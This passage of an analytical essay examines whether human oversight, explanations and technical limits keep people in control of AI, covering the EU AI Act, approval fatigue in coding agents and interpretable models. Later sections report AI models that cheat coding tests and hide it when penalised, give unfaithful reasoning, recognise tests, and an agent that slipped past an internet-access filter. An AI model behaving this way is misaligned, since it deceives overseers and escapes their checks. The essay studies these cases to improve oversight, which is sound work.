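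Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. This suggests that a laboratory without such help would still work at more than half the speed. The disadvantage of caution is therefore not yet enormous, but it might still matter, because a company that works at 60% of its rivals' speed will probably lose customers and investors. The finding concerns one company at one time, and the pace could double later.

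In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI, including loss of human agency, for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study ran three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers.

The panel gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, assuming that governments and companies take practical precautions. It gave the five most severe risks more than 10%. Loss of agency was not among those five, so the panel put it between 5% and 10%. It rated some of the supposed causes higher. Without new precautions, it gave competition between AI developers or states a 16.6% chance of leading to catastrophe. Concentration of power, and inequality and unemployment, stayed above 10% even with precautions. On this evidence, the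 panel was closer to Davidson, who expects a few people to gain power, than to Kulveit, who thinks everyone could lose it.

The study is still a poor test of the hypothesis. Five years is short for a process that might take decades. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society, and none of these has to be permanent. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the percentages summarise what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

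The International AI Safety Report 2026 treats risks to people's autonomy separately from loss of control. It cites early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias. These are effects on individuals, and a society with many careless users can still have competent engineers and working courts and elections.

### What would count for and against it

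The hypothesis is useful only if some observations could count against it. Each step predicts something researchers could look for over the next few years.

| Step | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people because they need them | Governments that come to rely less on wages and human staff give citizens fewer services or rights | Such governments go on serving people who do no paid work |
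| AI reduces the need for people | Pay and employment fall across most occupations, and displaced workers find no new ones | Workers move to tasks that AI makes more valuable |
| Competition penalises human decisions | Organisations that keep people in charge keep losing ground, and rules to protect them collapse | Such organisations survive, or rivals agree on limits and obey them |
| Losses in one sphere weaken the others | People who lose income also lose cases, elections and press coverage they would once have won | Job losses produce movements that change the law |

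The table omits growth in the use of AI because both sides expect it. Attempts to return work to people would be more informative. If a hospital, a ministry or an AI laboratory went back to human-led work for a month every year, it could record how much disruption this caused. If the disruption stayed level, that would count against the hypothesis. If it grew every year until managers cancelled the exercise as too dangerous, that would be some of the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, and it would be available while the organisation still had people who remembered how to do the work.

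## Does a human overseer keep people in control?

Many laws require human oversight to try to stop decisions from passing entirely to machines. For example, a city might let software flag benefit claims as suspicious, but require an official to confirm each flag before anyone loses money.

The official can protect claimants only if her job allows it. She needs to know the benefit rules and the kinds of mistakes the software makes. She also needs time. If she has 120 flagged claims to review in an eight-hour day, she can spend four minutes on each. She needs information from outside the software, such as payslips, to check its scores against. She needs the authority to reject a flag, and a reason to use it. If her manager makes her explain every rejection but never an acceptance, it is easiest for her to agree with the software.

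### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do the overseeing must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
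- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But if lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, where a false match can do a great deal of harm.

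Article 14 covers knowledge, information and the technical means to intervene. Article 26 adds that organisations using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that a reviewer must catch. But oversight is only one of the Act's requirements for these systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also lists risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity.

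The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier delayed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to The National Law Review. For AI built into products such as machinery, toys and lifts, they begin on 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

### Green's case against oversight policies

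A law requiring human oversight might not help if people are bad at overseeing algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines, court rulings and manuals from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that officials should use their own discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

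Agencies can easily get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having a clerk click "confirm" on every case. Some laws let people request a human review after the decision, but this helps only those who know to ask. The EU's data protection supervisor points out that people may not know software was involved (EDPS, 2025).

Green argues that officials with real discretion usually use it badly. When London police tested live facial recognition, they judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrule risk scores, they frequently do so to jail defendants whose scores were low enough for release. Several studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

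Green mentions one exception. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. When a technical fault produced wrong scores, the screeners overrode many of them. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had their own evidence to check the score against.

Second, Green argues that oversight policies make bad algorithms seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, all the court's worries about errors and bias return.

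Oversight also gives institutions someone to blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Yet he had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Detectives could still get useful leads from such a tool if they treated every match as probably false, but automation bias makes that unlikely. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective, since they chose the tool.

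He would replace these policies with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for an important decision, an agency would have to justify it in writing. Some uses would be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in tests. If the decision follows fixed rules and the algorithm is reliable, the decision can rely mostly on the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, only people should decide. In between, people should decide unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

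An agency that wanted human reviewers would also have to show that the reviewers could do the job, first in experiments with ordinary people and then with the officials themselves. It would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar rule for surveillance technology since 2018, which requires the city council's approval.

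The testing requirement is the best part of this proposal, because it puts the burden of proof on the agency. Robodebt's averaging formula would have failed such a test. I am less sure about democratic approval, because Dutch politicians wanted to look tough on benefit fraud, and an elected body might well have approved the childcare risk model.

### Professionals and a biased adviser

European Commission researchers have since tested whether professionals stop an algorithm from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

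The "applicants" were 528 other people who had done timed addition problems and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The researchers paid the professionals according to how many problems a chosen applicant had got right or how much that applicant had repaid.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received recommendations from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

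The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided without a model favoured women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair model, and turned into discrimination against women among those who used the generic one. The fair model did not reduce bias based on nationality.

But they often ignored the advice. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. A model can still change who gets hired, because its advice pushes many separate decisions in the same direction. Frequent disagreement with the software therefore doesn't show that a reviewer was unaffected by it.

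Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion and conclude that people overrode the fair model partly to suit their own prejudices. But they also found that people's stated preferences affected their choices equally whether they had the fair model, the other model or no model. The professionals seem to have already had their biases, and the models neither removed nor strengthened them.

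In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They had the authority to intervene but little reason to. The experiment involved only a few euros and an artificial job, so real recruiters, who meet candidates and risk lawsuits, might behave differently. Still, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

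Recent experience may make officials more careful. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report a Dutch experiment in which participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. This pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants they tested shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, but their results can't show how long that would last.

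### When checking makes things worse

Like a doctor who checks a program's advice, a reviewer helps only if she fixes more errors than she adds. For yes-or-no decisions, that depends on three numbers:

- *e*, the share of the system's decisions that are wrong
- *h*, the share of those errors that she catches and reverses
- *f*, the share of correct decisions that she wrongly reverses.

She fixes *e* × *h* of all decisions and spoils (1 − *e*) × *f* of them. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if:

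*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 50 errors. A reviewer who catches 40% of those errors fixes 20. If she also reverses 5% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds 47.5 errors on average, and the total rises from 50 to 77.5. She would reduce the total only if she reversed fewer than about one in 48 correct decisions.

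If the same reviewer checked a system that was wrong 20% of the time, she would fix 80 errors and add 40. Her review therefore reduces errors when the system is inaccurate but adds more than it fixes when the system is accurate. So human review looks most useful in the cases where Green thinks an agency should repair the algorithm or stop using it.

The rule treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. Suppose every error the first reviewer fixes would have cost a family its rent money, and every error she adds overpays someone. If the first kind is three times as bad as the second, her 20 corrections count as 60 and outweigh the 47.5 errors she adds.

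She can also do better by checking fewer cases. Suppose the software gives each decision a confidence score, and 30 of the 100 lowest-scoring decisions are wrong. If she reviews only those 100, she fixes 12 errors and adds 3.5, and has ten times as long for each case. But she will miss every error in the decisions with higher scores.

### Approving what an agent does

Overseeing an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, is harder than checking a single yes-or-no decision. A coding agent may read files, write programs and run commands for hours. Many agents ask permission before certain actions, so their users face a long series of small decisions. Users can stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue.

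Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

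The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also published the results while announcing that an automated check would replace most permission requests, so it had a reason to make human approval look ineffective. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, so adding their review to the check would have helped very little.

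Many users stop approving individual actions. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point switched off permission requests or told Claude Code not to ask again before running commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study, which found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give it more freedom. But experienced users also interrupt it more often during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Interrupting the agent may be better oversight than approving each action, as long as users are watching when something goes wrong.

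In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to supervise the agent while doing her own work, and it produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them. She starts to take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. As the agent does more of the work, she gets less practice at the skills she needs to judge it.

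Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop. Companies may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and train the next version on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the company will train its agent to produce more such output, and users will find it even harder to notice problems. They do not show that this has happened.

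The argument is better supported for attention than for skill. The drop from 17% to 5% would be expected if approving requests wears people down, although testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached more requests. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim of lasting damage partly on the experiment that recorded brain activity during essay writing, but that experiment did not show that anyone had lost an ability.

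Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for users to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise an action partway through a plan they may not have followed. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. That is plausible for users without support, but the right tools and working conditions might still help.

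### Making oversight work

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to slow users down at important decisions. An agent could ask users to record their own decision before it shows its recommendation, or offer several options instead of one to accept or reject. At other times, they want the agent to interrupt less, acting freely within set limits and then presenting a finished batch of work for review. Claude Code's users already behave as if they prefer this, since they reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action.

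Employers would have to change working conditions too. They could enforce breaks, split long reviews between several people, and rotate staff between tasks or between working with and without AI. They could also make sure that whoever approves an agent's work does not benefit from approving it, because someone who does, such as a developer with a deadline that night, is a poor judge of whether the work is ready.

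Mitchell and colleagues did not test these remedies and call for others to do so. There is evidence for some of them from other settings, but two of those below are entirely new.

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Recording one's own answer first | Reduced overreliance in several experiments with one-off advice, but similar measures failed in a study of psychiatric risk |
| Breaks and rotation | Based on research into fatigue and automation, not on trials by Mitchell and colleagues |
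| Regular work without AI | Pilots with recent practice fly more precisely, but nobody knows how much practice is enough |
| Planting known errors | Anthropic's study shows that they can measure attention, but not that they improve it |
| Tracking whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise | New proposal, untested |
| Tracking whether an agent's style changes as its user tires | New proposal, untested |

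Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job. If an employer rewards longer reviews, for instance, staff can leave a file open without reading it.

Planted errors are harder to cheat. An organisation could also use them to measure *h* in the break-even rule, and use a set of cases known to be correct to measure *f*. Planted errors might also help reviewers notice real ones, because people are bad at spotting things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. The planted errors would have to resemble the system's real ones, though, or reviewers would learn to recognise the tests.

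## Does an explanation give control back?

A reviewer might catch more errors if the software gave reasons for its decisions, and the person affected might be able to object to those reasons. Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell distinguish three uses for an explanation: understanding the refusal, contesting it, and finding out what she could change to get the loan next time. They propose a counterfactual explanation, which names a change in her data that would have led to a different result.

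### One refusal, explained

In an invented example, the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 600 points:

score = 500 + (4 × income in thousands of euros) + (10 × years in current job) − (percentage of credit limit in use)

The woman earns €35,000 and has had her job for two years. According to the bank's records, she owes €4,000 on cards with a total limit of €5,000, so she is using 80% of it. Her score is 500 + 140 + 20 − 80 = 580. The bank could tell her that she would have got the loan if she had owed €3,000, because using 60% of her limit would have given her exactly 600 points.

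She can now pay off €1,000 and apply again. Or she may notice that the bank failed to record one of her repayments and that she owes only €1,500. Her correct score would then be 630, and she would have grounds to contest the refusal.

But the bank chooses which counterfactual to give her. Earning €5,000 more or staying in her job for another two years would also have brought her to 600, and neither is much use to someone who needs the money this month. The explanation also doesn't guarantee approval, since the bank may change its formula before she has paid off the debt.

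A counterfactual can also hide unfairness. Suppose the formula starts at 530 and deducts 30 points from everyone in her part of town. She still scores 580, so the bank can truthfully tell her that she would have succeeded if she had owed €1,000 less. She won't learn that the same application from another district would have scored 610 and been approved.

She would see the deduction if the bank gave her the whole formula, which is easy when it fits on one line. For a complicated model, *Slave to the Algorithm?* (Edwards and Veale, 2017) describes what a general account might contain: the model's purpose, the data it learned from, its accuracy for different groups and the variables that matter most on average. This could help an auditor look for discrimination, but it would be less useful to the applicant, because the average importance of income does not tell her why the bank refused her.

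Edwards and Veale think explanations of single cases are more promising for the people affected. An organisation could tell someone what change would have led to a different result. It could also show her the most similar past cases, describe the kind of people who got the same result, or report how often the model is wrong about people like her.

Even these explanations have limits. In a complicated model, an applicant may find that either raising or lowering the same figure would get her accepted, and she will reasonably wonder why the model works that way. Some variables also mean nothing to people. LinkedIn has claimed to hold more than 100,000 variables on each user for its models, and a variable might be something like how long a person takes to click.

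People with unusual lives may also get the worst explanations. An explanation that simplifies a model has to leave out some unusual cases, and Edwards and Veale suspect that people with such cases are especially likely to ask for an explanation. They found no research that had tested this.

### The transparency fallacy

Many commentators believed that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained a right to an explanation. Before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, Edwards and Veale argued that such a right would help fewer people than those commentators hoped.

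Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The word "solely" excludes many important systems, because they only advise a person who makes the final decision. The risk scores used in American courts would fall outside the article for this reason, even if a judge followed them every time. It was also unclear whether a program that only estimates a probability makes a "decision".

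The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let her involve a human, give her view and contest the decision. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties of its own.

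Article 15 looked more useful because it lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. But lawyers disagreed about whether this meant the reasons for a particular decision or only a general description of the system, and companies could object that an answer would reveal trade secrets.

Edwards and Veale's deeper objection would apply even to a generous right to an explanation. Individuals would still have to find the problem and fight it, and most lack the time, money and expertise. Edwards and Veale compare this to online consent, where people click "agree" on privacy policies they haven't read and companies treat the click as permission. They call the belief that a right to an explanation puts people in control a "transparency fallacy".

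People may not want an explanation. In a case that reached the EU's highest court, Mario Costeja González objected that a Google search for his name led to an old newspaper page about a debt he had long since paid. He wanted Google to remove the link, and did not seem interested in how its algorithm had ranked the page.

This is a strong argument against relying on explanations alone, but a weaker one against providing them at all. Edwards and Veale accept that an explanation may help someone overturn a credit refusal, as it would for the applicant whose repayment the bank overlooked.

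Edwards and Veale also consider other rights in the GDPR, such as having personal data erased or moved to another company. Erasing one person's data rarely changes a trained model much, and European regulators had advised that the right to move data does not cover what a company has inferred about someone. Edwards and Veale therefore put more hope in building better systems from the start, with impact assessments and certification, and in letting regulators and independent organisations examine whole systems. A regulator who compared thousands of applications could find the deduction for living in the wrong district, which no single applicant would see. They add that data protection authorities are often short of money and technical staff.

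### What European courts now require

The courts have since settled some of these doubts. In the first case, a lender turned down an applicant, who then asked the German credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated the applicant's score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against SCHUFA (case C-634/21). Calculating a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. Without this ruling, the agency could have said it had not decided anything, and the lender that it did not know how the score worked.

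The second case, C-203/22, was about how much an organisation has to explain. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that an organisation making an automated decision about someone must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Telling the person how different data would have changed the result may be an appropriate way to do this, which comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor easy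 to understand. If the organisation claims that an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The ruling makes Article 15 much more useful than Edwards and Veale could assume in 2017. But after winning a final judgment in Austria, the customer had to go back to court to enforce it, over a contract worth €120 a year. Few people would persist that long, so the case also supports Edwards and Veale's point about leaving individuals to do the work.

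Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" if an organisation used the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects her and that she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

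Article 86 officially applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page, and the July amendment that delayed the high-risk duties did not change that date. But the amendment also delayed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. So someone refused a loan can already cite Article 86, but it may have little effect until the end of 2027.

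Some borrowers may have to wait longer, because the amended text on EUR-Lex exempts high-risk systems already in use before the delayed rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender that keeps an old scoring program unchanged could argue that Article 86 does not cover it.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

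Explanations are also supposed to help users spot a system's mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), using experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw how the model calculated its price from features such as size and number of bathrooms, while others saw only the result.

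People who saw how a simple model worked were better at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow its advice more closely when that would have helped. They were also worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake, such as overvaluing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied explanations of single answers in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Participants either judged whether reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. They did better with the advice than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

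More recent experiments with language models found similar results. In a 2025 study of 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Mark Steyvers and colleagues also reported in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

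Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help, and found that explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve alone but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. A cited source can help in a similar way if the reader opens it. But if an explanation only lists the words in a review that an AI weighted heavily, the reader still has to judge the review themselves.

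Most of these participants were doing short online tasks with little at stake, so the results may not apply to a loan officer or a doctor. They also provide little evidence about an applicant who has been refused a loan. She isn't deciding whether to trust the algorithm's advice, and she knows things about her finances that the bank does not. An explanation that would make a reviewer too trusting could still show her that the bank has the wrong figure for her debt.

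### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks organisations should avoid the problem by using models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation added to a complicated model must sometimes be wrong about it. If the explanation always matched the model, the organisation could use the explanation instead. If it matches the model in 90% of cases, one applicant in ten may get a false reason for the decision.

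Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, the commercial risk score that the Wisconsin court allowed judges to consider. An algorithm that searches for short sets of rules produced this alternative from data on defendants in Florida:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict that police will arrest him again within two years.
2. Otherwise, predict an arrest if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
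3. Otherwise, predict an arrest if the defendant has more than three prior offences.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check every fact they use, and anyone can see that they count being a young man against him. He can't change his age, and a judge may refuse to use such a rule at all, but people can argue about whether it is fair without having to find out what it is.

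Rudin argues that readable models, which many engineers expect to be less accurate, often lose no real accuracy when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as income or number of previous convictions. People's future behaviour is so hard to predict that many different models do about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. In a 2018 competition to explain decisions on home loans, she and her colleagues submitted a readable model that performed about as well as the complicated ones.

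Her argument is less convincing for photographs, speech and ordinary text, where large neural networks are far more accurate than any model a person could read. Even on financial data, complicated models are sometimes slightly more accurate. For a lender that processes a million applications a year, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 10,000 more wrong decisions. The lender would have to weigh those against the errors that people could find and correct in a readable model, which it can only do by building and testing both models.

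*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The project produced a set of readable rules from patient data, including one that linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The hospital had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that asthma looked protective in the data. A program that used this pattern to decide whom to send home could have killed people, even if its predictions were accurate in testing.

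A neural network was the most accurate model in the project, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because they could not tell what similar mistakes it had learned. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues built a readable model that was about as accurate as the best alternatives they tried. This model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but doctors could see and remove it.

Caruana's team had medical knowledge and time to examine the whole model before anyone used it, while participants in the apartment experiments judged one case after another. That difference may explain why a readable model helped the team but made the participants worse at catching errors. Readable models probably help most when experts inspect them in advance, and a clerk with four minutes per case may gain little from seeing the weights.

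### When a language model explains itself

Language models seem to offer an easier solution, because anyone can ask one to explain its answer. Many also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps often improve the answer, and they look like a record of how the model reached it.

The steps a model writes out may not accurately record how it reached its answer. It produces them the same way as its other text, by repeatedly calculating which piece of text should come next, and much of that calculation never appears in the text. Training usually rewards the model for good answers, and a model can give a good answer with an inaccurate account of how it got there.

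In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and the two results combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

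The difference matters more when a model's explanation leaves out something that changed its answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor believed a certain answer was right. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

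A lender that used a language model could face the same problem. The model might write that an applicant has too much debt when her name had changed the decision. The lender might discover this by running the same application under several names, but not by reading the model's reasons more carefully.

Written reasoning can still help people catch misconduct. A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, but a long and difficult task may force it to work through its plan in text. Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that people can tell what it is doing from its reasoning and other visible behaviour. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat the tests, and it often wrote openly about cheating. When they penalised it for writing this, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

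Monitorability can also decline from one model to the next. OpenAI has reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, one of its most capable models. A safeguard that relies on reading a model's reasoning may therefore weaken as models become able to do more harm. Customers cannot easily check this. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, for example, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning.

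Researchers are also trying to read a network's internal representations, without relying on what the model writes. These representations are patterns of numbers that correspond to concepts such as a city or a person's nationality. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported further progress in reading them. An expert with such methods might notice that a model represented an applicant's nationality internally even though nationality never appeared in its written reasons.

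Finding that pattern would not prove that nationality affected the decision, so the expert would have to alter the pattern and see whether the answer changed. A complete explanation is even harder to get. Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. Later methods may do better, but the expert would still need access to the model's internal numbers, which most leading companies do not share. A refused applicant would have to find someone who has that access and is willing to look.

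## Which technical limits work on a system nobody can see into?

Few organisations can study the inside of a large AI model, and many can't even read the code of the ordinary software they rent. But they can control a system from outside. They can test what it does, limit what it can access and how fast it can act, monitor its results and introduce it gradually. If it goes wrong, they can return to an earlier version, switch it off or do the work another way. Each of these measures misses some failures. Financial markets provide good examples, because trading programs fail quickly and regulators publish detailed accounts of the failures.

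### What a clean test proves

Suppose a bank tests a payments program on *n* transactions and finds no errors. The earlier calculation for a program that passed 1,000 test cases works for any number of independent trials. The 95% upper bound is the error rate *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

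*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

To support a claim that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000, the bank needs about 300,000 trials with no errors. If it finds one error, it needs about 474,000 trials in total.

Testing can't establish the very low failure rates that some machines need, as Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued about software in 1993. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To support that figure by testing alone, they would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying with one aircraft.

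The formula also relies on assumptions that are often false. One, as with medical software, is that the test cases resemble the real ones. A bound calculated from an ordinary week in March may not hold in the week before Christmas, when customers make different kinds of payments.

The upper bound also assumes that the trials are independent. The bank might reach 300,000 trials by taking 300 real payments and changing each one slightly in 1,000 ways. If all the versions of a payment succeed or fail together, the bank has effectively run only 300 trials. The upper bound is then 1%, a thousand times higher than the bank thinks.

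The formula also holds only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have revealed this, but researchers found it by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Language models may create a similar problem without anyone intending it. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could often tell a test from real use, although not as well as people could.

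### Permissions and caps

A bank can let its program prepare payments but not send money to a new recipient. This limit works whether a bug, a hacker or a hidden aim causes the program to attempt such a transfer, so nobody has to predict what will go wrong. But it doesn't prevent harm from actions that the bank allows, such as paying an existing supplier twice.

The barrier may also have a gap. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

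Capping the size and speed of a program's permitted actions limits the damage they can do. If a bank's program can send at most €20,000 a minute, and staff need 30 minutes to notice a fault and stop it, the bank can lose at most €600,000. The bank can calculate the cap it needs by dividing the loss it could survive by the time staff need to respond.

Caps miss harm that builds up slowly or is spread over many people. Robodebt's false debts averaged about $4,000 each, so a cap high enough to allow genuine debts would have let most of them through.

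### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a software fault. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) shows how several safeguards failed on the same morning.

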